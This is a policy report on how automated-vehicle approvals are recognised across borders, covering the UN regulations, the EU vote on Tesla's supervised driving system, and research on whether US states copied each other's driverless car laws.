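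A Regulation 185 certificate could help a car meet the technical condition in Article 34bis of the Vienna road traffic convention, but each country still has to pass its own law on operating such cars.

The line between product and use is also less clear than the treaty's wording suggests. Under Britain's 2024 act, the transport secretary will decide whether a car can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A manufacturer with a UN approval might argue that a new examination of how the car drives amounts to the "further testing" that Article 3 rules out. The government could reply that it is deciding how people may use the car on British roads, which the treaty leaves to it. The government has the better argument, because the treaty refers to markets, not roads. But if many countries asked for the same evidence again before allowing cars on their roads, the approval would save manufacturers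 very little. In March, before the vote, the carmakers' international association, OICA, welcomed the drafts and asked for further harmonisation of the rules on using the technology.

### The Mercedes that stopped at the border

Countries already have some practice with this under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping in Level 3 cars and has been in force since January 2021. At first it allowed a car to drive itself only in its own lane, at up to 60 km/h, on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

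In December 2021, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority granted Mercedes-Benz the first approval under the regulation, for its Drive Pilot system. Buyers of the S-Class and the electric EQS could order it from May 2022. The driver could watch a film while the car followed the vehicle in front, in heavy traffic, daylight and good weather, on about 13,000 kilometres of German motorway. BMW began selling a similar system in its 7 Series in Germany in March 2024. In December 2024, the authority approved a faster version of Drive Pilot, for up to 95 km/h.

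Every country that applied Regulation 157 had to accept these approvals. Mercedes could sell an S-Class with Drive Pilot in Austria or France, and no authority there could demand another test of the lane keeping. But in Europe both companies offered their systems for use only in Germany, so a driver going from Munich to Salzburg had to take the wheel before the border.

Traffic law explains part of this. Since 2017, German law has let drivers take their attention off the road while a Level 3 system is driving. In a country whose traffic code still required constant attention, a driver who did the same would have broken the law, even in an approved car. Some countries have since changed their codes, including France in 2022 and Switzerland in 2025.

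The system must also follow the rules of the country it is in. In Germany, drivers in a traffic jam have to open a corridor for ambulances between the left-hand lane and the one beside it, but not every neighbouring country requires this. A manufacturer therefore needs new software, maps and evidence for each country, even though the feature works mainly in slow motorway traffic.

Commercial reasons probably mattered at least as much as legal ones. France had allowed Level 3 driving on its roads by autumn 2022, but Mercedes did not bring Drive Pilot there. The option cost thousands of euros and few customers bought it. In January 2026 the German press reported that Mercedes would leave it out of the revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. Honda's Level 3 Legend, which the Japanese government approved under national law before Regulation 157 took effect, was an even smaller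 experiment. Honda leased about a hundred of them, all in Japan.

The United States is not a party to the 1958 Agreement, so Mercedes's German certificate had no legal force in Nevada or California. The company obtained permission in both states in 2023 through each state's own procedure.

Robotaxi companies may have more reason than Mercedes did to expand abroad, because they earn money from every additional city. They also need more permissions. Regulation 157 shows how little an approval achieves by itself, but it is a poor guide to how hard robotaxi companies will try to enter new markets.

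Regulators have been trying to fix how Regulation 157 deals with cars that cross borders. Under a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer would have to explain how it had checked the traffic rules and what tests it had run for each territory where the system can be active. The approving authority would notify the other countries at least 30 days before granting approval, so that they could object. OICA and the suppliers' association, CLEPA, opposed the compulsory advance notice but were willing to share documents and a list of the territories covered. The forum's working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments on the subject in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

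The advance notice is a sensible compromise between the German and Spanish authorities in the example above. The German authority would still decide, but Spanish officials, who know their own traffic code, could point out a mistake before the car went on sale.

### What the forum is still working on

Regulators began preparing to apply Regulation 185 before it was in force. A workshop on implementation, chaired by Canada, France and Japan, first met on 15 October 2026 and will run until November 2028. Countries can use it to raise questions of interpretation and compare how they handle them. It serves both treaties, so Chinese and American officials can take part alongside officials from countries that will have to accept each other's certificates. The working party has also sent the forum finished guidance for assessors, and adoption is planned for March 2027. The guidance adds no obligations,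 but it may do more than anything else to stop authorities from interpreting the same safety case differently.

A separate group has taken on changes to the text itself. At its October meeting in Sydney, Britain pointed out that people use the language of remote support loosely and proposed four categories:

- remote termination, which disables the system until somebody lifts the order;
- remote fleet management, where staff watch the cars but take no part in the driving;
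- remote assistance, where staff supply information and the system keeps driving;
- remote driving, where a person drives from a distance.

The British paper suggested agreeing on definitions first, which would add no new duties. Requirements might come later for how a car must behave when it expects remote help and doesn't get it. This happened to Baidu's cars in Wuhan, so the gap is serious. Until the forum fills it, each authority will have to look for the weakness in the manufacturer's safety case.

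Japan raised a different concern, about systems that use a single AI model for everything from recognising objects to choosing a path. These systems adapt well and depend less on detailed maps, but investigators may be unable to find out why one caused a crash. Japan proposed identifying the difficulties before deciding whether such systems need their own rules. The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through the manufacturer's procedures, as is done for safety management, so that a company would not need a new approval for each model update.

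Several of the items concern recognition. Britain and its certification agency have examined whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with tyres and glass. A developer that supplies five carmakers would then need one main assessment instead of five. But the developer might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear which of them was legally responsible for a fault.

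Another item is whether countries should recognise each other's audits of a company's safety management. Manufacturers have already faced this issue with cyber security. In September, OICA and CLEPA complained about a plan to make the authority that approves a vehicle also certify the manufacturer's management systems. Under that plan, a company seeking vehicle approvals in several countries might have to get the same system certified two or three times.

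The group rewriting the text is due to hold its first formal meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Its deadlines are October 2027 for the first round of amendments and October 2028 for the last, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and it must deliver its drafts by January 2029. The amendments could weaken approvals that companies obtain in the meantime, because the 1958 Agreement obliges countries to accept approvals granted under the latest version of a regulation, but those granted under an older version only for as long as the amendments provide. A company that wins approval in 2027 may therefore need a new one a few years later to keep its right to be accepted abroad.

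## What happened after the Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised driving system?

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, became the first in the European Union to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). No rule obliged other countries to accept this approval, whereas the 1958 Agreement had obliged them to accept Germany's approval of the Mercedes lane-keeping system. By early December eleven other member states had chosen to accept it. The 27 governments were due to meet on 15 December and might vote on extending the approval to the whole EU.

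Despite its original name, the system is driver assistance. It steers, brakes and changes lanes in towns as well as on motorways, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel as long as they keep watching the road. The RDW says that a car with the system "is not self-driving". A country that accepts the approval doesn't have to decide who the driver is or who may sell rides, so accepting it is a much smaller step than accepting a robotaxi. The case can still show how regulators treat a foreign approval of driving software when they are free to refuse it.

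### The exemption route

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that help a driver who remains in control. Manufacturers must take measures to prevent drivers from relying too much on the system, including visual, audible and haptic warnings, and must report safety-critical incidents (Electrek, 2026). Under the treaty, an approval that fully met this regulation would be valid in every country that applies the regulation.

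Tesla's system did not fully meet the regulation. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, argued in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that the system went beyond what even the next version would allow. The obstacle was the combination of hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, on city streets and country roads.

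For such cases the EU has an exemption, in Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018). The manufacturer must explain which rules its technology conflicts with, and prove with test results that it is at least as safe as those rules require. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. A national authority may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. It must send its file to the European Commission and the other member states without delay.
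2. Any other member state's authority may accept that approval for its own territory by informing the first authority in writing. The article does not require it to test anything.
3. The Commission proposes a decision for the whole EU, and the member states vote on it in a committee, the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles.
4. If the Commission authorises the approval, it lasts at least 36 months. The Commission may attach restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles.

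Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, its hands-free system for motorways. Tesla's request was far broader because it included towns.

Article 40 also requires the Commission to propose changing a UN regulation once it has authorised an exemption from it. ETSC concluded that the committee was in effect choosing Europe's policy on hands-off driving while it appeared to judge one company's product. That is largely right, although the Commission can only propose the amendment, not impose it, in Geneva, where Britain and Japan had already asked for a pause in work on these systems.

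### Twelve approvals and one assessment

A Tesla policy manager lobbied Swedish officials four days after the Dutch decision, before regulators had reviewed any documents, according to emails obtained by Reuters and reported in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. The company also asked Estonia and Finland to recognise the approval. Estonia agreed within seven weeks and Finland after seven months. Sweden had not agreed by late November.

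| Date in 2026 | Countries added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | The Netherlands | 1 |
| By 29 May | Lithuania, Estonia | 3 |
| By 12 June | Belgium, Denmark | 5 |
| By early October | Slovenia, the Czech Republic and one more | 8 |
| By the end of October | Latvia, the tenth; Croatia and Slovakia had also joined | 10 |
| 10 November | Finland | 11 |
| About 20 November | Italy | 12 |

ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) and its June letter to ministers give the dates for the first five countries. Prior (2026) gives the full list in *Foreign Policy Journal*. Greece is not on the list, though the Greek transport ministry said in May that it would bring forward a bill to recognise the Dutch approval.

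Most of these countries seem to have examined little for themselves. Slovenia did not test the system, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. Its infrastructure minister reposted Tesla's announcement with the words "Developing Slovenia", which suggests looking modern was part of the appeal. In May the mobility minister of Flanders, the northern region of Belgium, authorised a test programme of about 5,000 kilometres. That is enough to show whether the car misreads Belgian signs or priority rules, but far too short to measure safety.

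The twelve approvals rest mainly on one assessment. The RDW described its work in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, after a debate in the Dutch parliament in June. Over more than 18 months, it carried out over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, totalling more than 3,000 hours. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres that test cars had driven in Europe using the system, with data from recent Teslas that lacked it. Its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

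The RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had by then driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents". Euronext's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* reported Tesla's own figures of 23.6 million kilometres, with no motorway collisions and three collisions on smaller roads. This record is reassuring about gross faults, but the distance is too short to compare death rates. The record also reflects the drivers' supervision as well as the software, and neither the RDW nor Tesla said how often drivers had to step in.

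The RDW made its own safety claim more modest over the same months. In its first explanation, it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict driver monitoring. In June it wrote "at least as safe as", which is closer to the Article 39 test and easier to defend.

Because driving software changes often, a country that accepts another's approval also relies on that authority's judgement of later versions. When the RDW approved a set of changes to the system in early November, it decided that the original approval did not need amending and informed the nine other countries that had accepted that approval, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report.

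### Speed

Tesla's system let the driver set a margin above the speed limit, originally up to 50%. On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the car could drive at 75 km/h, where it would hit a pedestrian with more than twice the energy it would have at 50. France and Sweden withheld support mainly over speeding. ETSC went further and asked governments to reject two of the system's speed functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026).

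Germany's transport ministry instead negotiated with Tesla, and announced on 6 October that they had agreed to let the system exceed the speed limit by at most 10% and that the ministry now favoured EU-wide approval. According to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*, the ministry accepted that slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes smooth traffic. The RDW approved the lower margin on 3 November (Afonso 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car.

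At 55 km/h on that street, the car would carry 21% more kinetic energy than at the limit, so the change removes most of the danger. The change doesn't resolve ETSC's legal point, because a function that breaks the rules by allowing speeds 50% above the limit presumably still breaks them at 10%. According to Prior, the Belgian group Johanna.be recorded the system driving as much as 50% above the limit, though the group's tests may have taken place before the update reached the cars.

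### Winter roads

Regulators in Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands itself raised doubts in emails about speeding, icy roads and ways for drivers to get round the restrictions on phone use, according to a news summary, *Tesla’s FSD Must Win 55% States, 65% Population Vote After Safety Concerns*. The RDW replied to critics that its tests had included extreme weather, but it did not publish how much of the testing took place on ice.

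Denmark and Finland accepted the approval anyway. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, did so a week after the RDW approved the lower speed margin, as winter was beginning. ETSC had asked whether the RDW had tested the system in other member states and how it knew the system would be equally safe there. In its published account, the RDW refers to driving "in Europe" without naming countries.

### Whether drivers keep watching

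The car's sensors check whether the driver is looking at the road and has hands free to take the wheel. If not, the system warns the driver, and after repeated inattention it locks them out for a time. The RDW relies heavily on this monitoring.

ETSC believes monitoring can reduce the problem but not remove it. People supervise a machine less well the more competent it appears, because their minds wander when nothing goes wrong. ETSC cited a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board, on 31 March, that over-reliance had contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which European authorities had also approved. It also asked the RDW how the Tesla responds to a driver holding a phone.

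American evidence about Tesla is harder to use. In September, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep, a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). NHTSA was already investigating the American version for running red lights and for failing to detect when glare or other conditions impaired its cameras. The RDW maintains that the European software is too different for a direct comparison. If so, Tesla can't use its American mileage as evidence for the European version either. In a Reuters investigation in May, ten of the eleven independent researchers consulted considered Tesla's American safety statistics misleading, which gave regulators another reason to set that mileage aside.

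Tesla made further changes in November. On 16 November the RDW approved a requirement that drivers hold the wheel when driving above 130 km/h, as San Vicente (2026) reported in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*. The requirement mainly affects driving on German motorways without a speed limit and changes nothing in towns, where ETSC was most worried. The system also now warns inattentive drivers earlier.

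### The name and the sealed file

Germany called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and in October Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. It kept the old name in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The change required little of Tesla and removes a name that invited misuse of the system.

The public still can't see the evidence. Popa reports that Tesla asked the authorities to keep its safety file sealed. The RDW replied that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval, so it can't always give details. NHTSA, by contrast, let the public read a redacted version of Zoox's application. European governments can read the Dutch file before they vote, but outsiders have no formal way to question it or address the committee, which meets in private.

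Two disputes over the review make its secrecy matter more. In June Reuters reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. The RDW denied it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026), and the Dutch infrastructure minister told parliament that the approval had not been based on Tesla's statistics. In October, further emails showed that Tesla had pressed the RDW to scale back its review and had objected to a bill of €365,000 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). The pressure may not have affected the review, but eleven other countries relied on it, and only officials with access to the file can check.

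### Why twelve countries are not enough

EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The table uses Eurostat's population figures for January 2025 and assumes that every country that accepted the Dutch approval would also vote for EU-wide approval.

| Countries in favour | States | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
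| The Netherlands and the ten that accepted before Italy | 11 | 15.5% |
| With Italy | 12 | 28.6% |
| With Germany | 13 | 47.2% |
| With France | 14 | 62.4% |
| Needed | 15 | 65% |

After seven months, the smaller countries that had recognised the system accounted for less than a sixth of the EU's population. Italy nearly doubled that share in a day. The 22 member states outside the five largest account for only 34% of the population, so even with support from all of them, Tesla needed at least two of the five largest.

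Opponents can block the proposal by keeping 13 states from voting yes, or by gathering at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the thresholds count all member states. While France was opposed, it could have blocked approval with Spain, Poland and Sweden, since the four countries hold about 36.6% of the population.

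On 4 December the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). That left thirteen uncommitted or opposed states with 37.6% of the population, so opponents would now need almost all of them to block authorisation. A yes from Spain, Poland or Romania alone would complete the majority, as would yes votes from two middle-sized countries, such as Greece and Portugal.

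France first opposed the system, then said in September that it would run its own tests. It also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads and respond quickly to French drivers' feedback. Reuters credits pressure from France, Germany and other countries for the lower speed margin and tighter driver monitoring. The countries that accepted the system early had allowed it with the 50% margin, and they got the safer version later largely because other governments had refused to follow them.

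### If the vote fails

The committee had not voted by 5 December, and it may not vote on the 15th. It discussed the file at earlier meetings without voting, and its December meeting moved twice, from the 1st to the 7th and then to the 15th. Faisal (2026) points out in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the draft agenda lists only a discussion "with possible vote". According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission had also written that the system still needed technical changes before EU-wide approval.

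Under Article 39, the provisional approval ends six months after the Commission formally refuses authorisation, and a refusal has to go through the same committee. Press reports warn that a rejection would end the national approvals, including the Dutch one, but a proposal that merely fell short of 65% would not be a refusal. The Commission could revise it and try again while Tesla continued to offer the system in the twelve countries, so a long deadlock would suit Tesla better than a formal refusal.

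After a formal refusal, cars built under the provisional approval before it expired could still be sold and put on the road in the countries that had accepted the approval. That rule works for parts the factory fits once, such as a new kind of headlamp or mirror, but Tesla sends its system by software update to cars that may be years old. It is unclear whether such a car would count as built in conformity with the provisional approval, or whether its owner could keep using the system.

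## Have US states copied each other's driverless car laws?

European governments could accept or refuse a Dutch certificate, but no US state issues an approval of a driving system for other states to accept, so only the laws themselves can spread. The states that allow deployment have passed laws with much in common. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) places these states on a range from very permissive Utah to heavily regulated California, and reports that no state bans driverless cars. A state that requires a licensed person on board, as New York did in 2023, comes close to banning them.

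Similar laws don't prove that states copied each other, because every legislature faced the same technology and heard from the same few companies. Many might have passed similar laws without looking at another state's. Policy diffusion occurs only when one state's choice changes the likelihood that another adopts the policy. To show diffusion, researchers need evidence that later states would have acted differently if the earlier ones had done nothing.

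### Four ways a law can spread

Researchers usually distinguish learning, competition, imitation and coercion.

A state's officials can learn from another state's driverless car law without copying it, by studying what the law did and choosing accordingly. Before the state had any rules on driverless cars, a report by Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center reviewed Nevada's and Florida's laws to discuss New Hampshire's options. New Hampshire later set up a body to study the technology.

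States compete when their legislators fear losing jobs or investment to a rival. Those legislators would then follow whichever state the companies favoured, whether or not its law had improved safety. In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) note that legislators who promote a new policy often point to competing states, particularly neighbours.

In imitation, a legislature copies another state's law because it admires or wants to resemble that state, without asking whether the law worked. One sign would be a clause that makes little sense in the state that copied it, such as a rule on sandstorms in Vermont.

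The federal government can coerce states by attaching conditions to money or overriding their laws, but it has done neither for driverless cars. Its vehicle regulator, NHTSA, has only advised states to read one another's laws, and a memo from the Montana Legislature quotes the advice that states should aim for "sufficient consistency" rather than identical rules. If Congress passed the SELF DRIVE bill of 2026, it would override state laws on how the driving system performs.

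Long-distance trucking gives states a reason to follow their neighbours that doesn't quite fit any of these four. A law that lets driverless trucks cross a state is more useful to a haulier if the next state on the route has one too. Jeff Farrah, who heads the driverless vehicle industry's trade association, wrote in RealClearPolicy's *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws* that state laws now let such trucks travel from Arizona to Florida and from Texas to North Dakota. A state that interrupts such a route has a motive to legislate even if it has learned nothing from its neighbours and doesn't compete with them.

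### How researchers look for copying

The commonest method is event history analysis. Researchers list every state that lacks a law in each year since the first state passed one, and ask what made some of them more likely to act that year. After a state adopts the law, it drops out of the data. Two political scientists, Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry, introduced the method in 1990 to study state lotteries, as Mallinson and Jansa (2025) recount in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*

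A basic version of the equation is:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *bN* + *cX* + *dt*

Here *P* is the chance that a state without the law passes it in a given year, and *N* is the share of its neighbours that already have it. *X* stands for the state's own traits, such as income or governing party, and *t* is the number of years since the first adoption. Researchers estimate *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from the data. If *b* is well above zero, states with a larger share of adopting neighbours were more likely to adopt, which researchers often take as a sign of diffusion.

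This can mislead. Suppose a robotaxi company wants to operate on dry roads, so its lobbyist visits every legislature in a group of dry states but none in a group of snowy ones. Each dry state then has a 30% chance of passing a law in any year, and each snowy state 5%. No legislature pays attention to another, and every state borders only states of its own kind.

| | Dry states | Snowy states |
|---|---|---|
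| Share with a law after three years | 66% | 14% |
| Chance that a remaining state adopts in year four | 30% | 5% |

A researcher who doesn't know about the lobbyist sees that states surrounded by adopters are six times as likely to adopt. Fitting the equation to year four gives a *b* of about 4, although the true value is zero. A *b* that high would mean that a state's odds of adopting are nearly 60 times higher when all its neighbours have the law than when none do. Adding the lobbyist's visits to *X* would correct the error, but the researcher would have to know about the visits and count them in fifty state capitals.

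Dyadic analysis instead studies pairs of states. For each pair and year, researchers record whether state B changed its law to be more like state A's, then test which features of the pair, such as a shared border or similar politics, made that more likely. This comes closer to measuring copying because it tracks movement towards a particular state's policy. It can also capture later amendments, whereas event history analysis normally drops a state once it has adopted a law.

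If a lobbyist gave the same draft to every state without a driverless car law, each new law would resemble the earlier ones, and a comparison of pairs of states would show them moving towards each other even if none had copied another. There are also far fewer independent observations than the number of pairs suggests. Fifty states make 2,450 ordered pairs a year, but one state's new law changes 49 of them at once.

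### What the studies found

Pedro Robles and Daniel Mallinson of Penn State applied dyadic analysis to driverless car law and conducted 13 interviews with officials from 12 states. In *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy in the American States* (2024), they concluded that learning between states, helped by intergovernmental organisations and private companies, drove the early adoptions. Income per head, ideology and economic uncertainty also influenced which states acted, according to Penn State's *Lehigh Valley, Harrisburg professors win best research article award*. Robles went further in that article, saying that states "don't compete" but work together.

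The interviews are good evidence that officials exchange information. Eight state transport departments also launched an online forum in June 2023 where public bodies and companies could share what they knew, according to a news list kept by PAVE, a group that promotes public education on automated vehicles. The interviews are weaker evidence that states don't compete. Robles describes the interviewees as chief information officers, who run a state's computer systems, but governors and legislators are the people most likely to worry about losing a car plant. Officials may also prefer to describe their decisions as learning from other states because that sounds more responsible than undercutting them.

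In an earlier, simpler case study from 2023, Mallinson, Robles and three other researchers sorted state laws passed from 2010 to 2023 by subject, using a database kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures. They found much more variety than copying would suggest. Eighteen states had authorised testing, while only five had laws on the privacy of data that vehicles collect. Northeastern states were cautious, and southern states such as Texas and Florida were more permissive.

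This case study describes the differences between states but doesn't test what caused them, and some of the variety comes from what the database includes. The database's commercial category includes a Connecticut power to enter private land to restore railway service and an Indiana change to fuel tax. Two of the five privacy laws don't specifically mention automated vehicles. Counting such provisions as adoptions of driverless car law would overstate adoption.

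*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) is the best guide to how state laws usually spread. It covers 602 policies adopted since the 1950s. For each state without a given law, DellaVigna and Kim compared the number of similar states, such as its nearest neighbours, that had adopted the law with the number expected by chance. For example, if 16 states have a law and 5 of a state's 15 nearest states are among them, the measure is close to 0, because chance predicts about 5. If 10 of the 15 are, the measure is almost 1. They used the same method for states with similar populations and economies, similar presidential votes, and the same party in control.

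The table gives their estimates of how strongly each kind of similarity predicted adoption. A higher number means a stronger link.

| States similar in | Earlier decade | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.36 (1970s) | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.23 (1980s) | 0.20 |
| Republican share of the vote | 0.10 (1970s) | 0.48 |
| Party control of the state government | Inconsistent before 2000 | 0.64 |

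Until 2000, a law was most likely to spread to nearby states. Location still matters as much, but party now matters more. In the 2010s, a state had on average about a 5% chance of passing a given law in a given year. Raising the measure for location from 0 to 1 would increase that chance to about 7.4%. In states where one party held the governorship and both houses of the legislature, the same increase in the measure for party control would bring it to about 9.1%.

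DellaVigna and Kim warn that these numbers don't prove influence, since neighbouring states may have the same needs or the same lobbyist. They also simulated how a law that began in California would spread. Under the patterns of the 1990s, it spread mainly through the West. Under those of the 2010s, it spread to Democratic states on the West Coast and in the Northeast, and Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it.

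Driverless car laws have spread differently. Utah and Arizona both have them, and Farrah lists California, Texas, Florida and Colorado as politically different states with such laws. The policy has 26 adopters, and in DellaVigna and Kim's data, the laws that reach about 20 are mostly bipartisan. Party may affect what the laws require more than whether a state has one, since California demands far more evidence than Texas.

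In *Deciphering Autonomous Vehicle Regulations with Machine Learning*, Bridgelall and Tolliver (2024) looked for traits of the 48 contiguous states that predicted whether a state let cars run without a human backup driver. The important traits included Democratic strength in the electoral college, port traffic, population density, road deaths and the needs of transit agencies. With 55 candidate traits and only 48 states, some of these links could easily be due to chance, although the researchers removed overlapping traits and tested their models on states left out of the fitting. Their models didn't include what other states had done, so the results can't show whether states copied each other.

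### An unfinished spread

Mallinson and Jansa studied how much the results of a diffusion study depend on when researchers carry it out. For each of 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted, they repeated an event history analysis, adding the next adoptions each time. The estimated influence of neighbours often changed a great deal until about 20 states had adopted the policy, then levelled off. The estimate for lotteries, for instance, settled at around 3.

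Statistical significance was less consistent. Neighbours' adoptions had a significant effect at any stage for only 22 of the 83 policies, and for some of those the effect did not stay significant. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes in court, it became significant after 30 states had adopted, lost significance at 40 and regained it at 48. Mallinson had seen a similar reversal in research on medical marijuana, where an early study found that laws spread between ideologically similar states, but a later study with more adoptions did not.

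With 26 adopters, driverless car law is past the least stable stage of adoption, but Robles and Mallinson set out to explain its early adoption. States that move early tend to have more resources and better contacts than those that follow, so learning may have mattered more to them than it will to the rest. The remaining states may also never act. Mallinson and Jansa deliberately chose 83 policies that nearly every state adopted, and a law that stops at about half the states could spread differently from all of them. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018) cautions more generally that event history analysis can explain how a particular policy spread but not much about what drives diffusion overall.

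### Where the shared wording came from

Matching text is more direct evidence of copying than matching dates, provided that researchers can trace the text to its source. Farrah's article lists features that the industry's trade association finds in the 25 deployment laws it counted in May 2024. A car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop, obey traffic law, and carry insurance and registration, and the company must give the police a "law enforcement interaction plan" for dealing with the car. A 2022 bill in the Oklahoma Legislature required a plan under that name before a fully autonomous vehicle could operate. The pattern is real, though the list slightly overstates the agreement, because Texas added its plan for emergency crews only in 2025.

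California's 2018 regulations for driverless testing already used the same name. Oklahoma, a Republican state that wanted to admit driverless cars, was therefore using a requirement from the country's strictest regulator, probably because police everywhere need to know how to switch off a car with nobody in it. This looks like one state learning from another, although companies that had already written a plan for California also had good reason to suggest the same requirement to Oklahoma.

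Shared definitions are weaker evidence of copying. Many states take their terms from SAE, the engineering society, so two laws can match because both drew on the same document. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Adopting and Adapting State Policies for Automated Vehicles* urged all states to adopt the same definitions so that developers would not have to check as many as 50 versions. A state that took this advice could have the same definitions as its neighbours without having read their laws.

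The most deliberate attempt to give states a common text came from the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom state governments appoint to draft model laws. Its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), for which Bryant Walker Smith served as reporter, covers deployment but not testing. The act's main idea is the "automated-driving provider", a company that declares to the state that it will be the legal driver of certain cars. Nobody could register an automated car unless a provider had accepted responsibility as its legal driver.

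The drafters cited California's testing law and a 2018 Ohio executive order as partial precedents, along with proposals from Australia's National Transport Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales. Britain later made a similar idea central to its 2024 act. No American state appears to have enacted the drafters' model.

The model act's failure isn't typical of the commission's work. The main database behind DellaVigna and Kim's study includes 187 of the commission's laws, and some have spread to most of the country. Timing was probably part of the problem. By June 2018, a year before the commission finished, 29 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on automated vehicles and governors in seven other states had issued orders, according to a National Academies report. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, praised the draft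 in *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* but advised states to wait until the commission had fixed two problems.

ATPRC's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (May 2021), from a research centre at the University of Alabama, summarised the model act and compared its subjects with the state's existing law. In 2024 Alabama, Kentucky and South Dakota all passed laws allowing fully autonomous vehicles, according to Route Fifty's *Self-driving cars aren’t here yet, but states are getting the rules ready* (2024). A legislature may not use a model act even when one is available, and companies had little reason to press for one that made them volunteer as the legal driver when other states let them in without that requirement.

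### General Motors writes a bill

Companies had more success with their own drafts, at least in getting legislators to introduce them. In December 2016 Michigan enacted a package known as the SAVE Act, which allowed fleets of driverless cars that passengers could order through an app. Smith pointed out in Stanford CIS's *Michigan moves forward with autonomous vehicle testing* that the first draft would have allowed only recognised vehicle manufacturers to take part in these "on-demand automated motor vehicle networks". General Motors could have run one, but Google and Uber could not. Michigan widened the bill to include Waymo after the company objected.

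General Motors then took the idea to other states. Legislators in four states said its lobbyists had asked them to sponsor such bills, according to Associated Press' *GM Pushing Self-Driving Car Rules That Undercut Competitors*. A sponsor in Illinois, Michael Zalewski, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had approached him, as Reason reported, and a sponsor in Tennessee said he had consulted the company. The company's lobbyist knew of at least ten states where the language was circulating, according to Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars*. General Motors denied trying to shut out rivals.

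By April 2017 only Michigan had enacted a version, though legislators had introduced similar bills in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Oregon and Tennessee, according to *The SAVe Act* (2017), a critique of the bills by the law firm WilmerHale. A researcher who compared only the texts and dates would conclude that Michigan's law was spreading to six other states within months. Because of the lobbyists' role, the pattern is much closer to the invented example of the dry states than to seven legislatures learning from one another.

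The idea of an on-demand network outlasted the restriction to carmakers. Utah's 2019 bill contained a framework for an "on-demand autonomous vehicle network". MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, compared this to Waymo's fleet in Arizona, and Waymo is the kind of company that Michigan's first draft would have excluded. The Utah bill would also have stopped cities from restricting driverless cars, as eight other states already did. West Virginia's 2022 law provides for on-demand networks too, according to Mallinson and colleagues. Legislators seem to have kept the parts that let services start and dropped the part that protected one company from its rivals.

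### Do states weaken their rules to compete?

If states compete for driverless car companies, each has a reason to set slightly looser rules than its rivals, and the rules should get weaker over time. Some states have tried to attract the industry this way. In December 2016 Uber moved its test cars from San Francisco to Arizona after California revoked their registrations, and Arizona's governor publicly welcomed them. The Detroit Regional Chamber's *Legislative Update* promoted Michigan's bills as a way to create jobs at a time when the state's dominance in cars was "increasingly under attack".

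Area Development's *Which Government Policies Will Drive the AV Sector Forward?* (2019), part of a guide for firms choosing where to build, also suggested that companies compare states by asking whether each allowed broad use of driverless technology or imposed burdens such as extra permits and registration. Mallinson and colleagues describe how a company then settles where the rules suit it and presses other places to change theirs.

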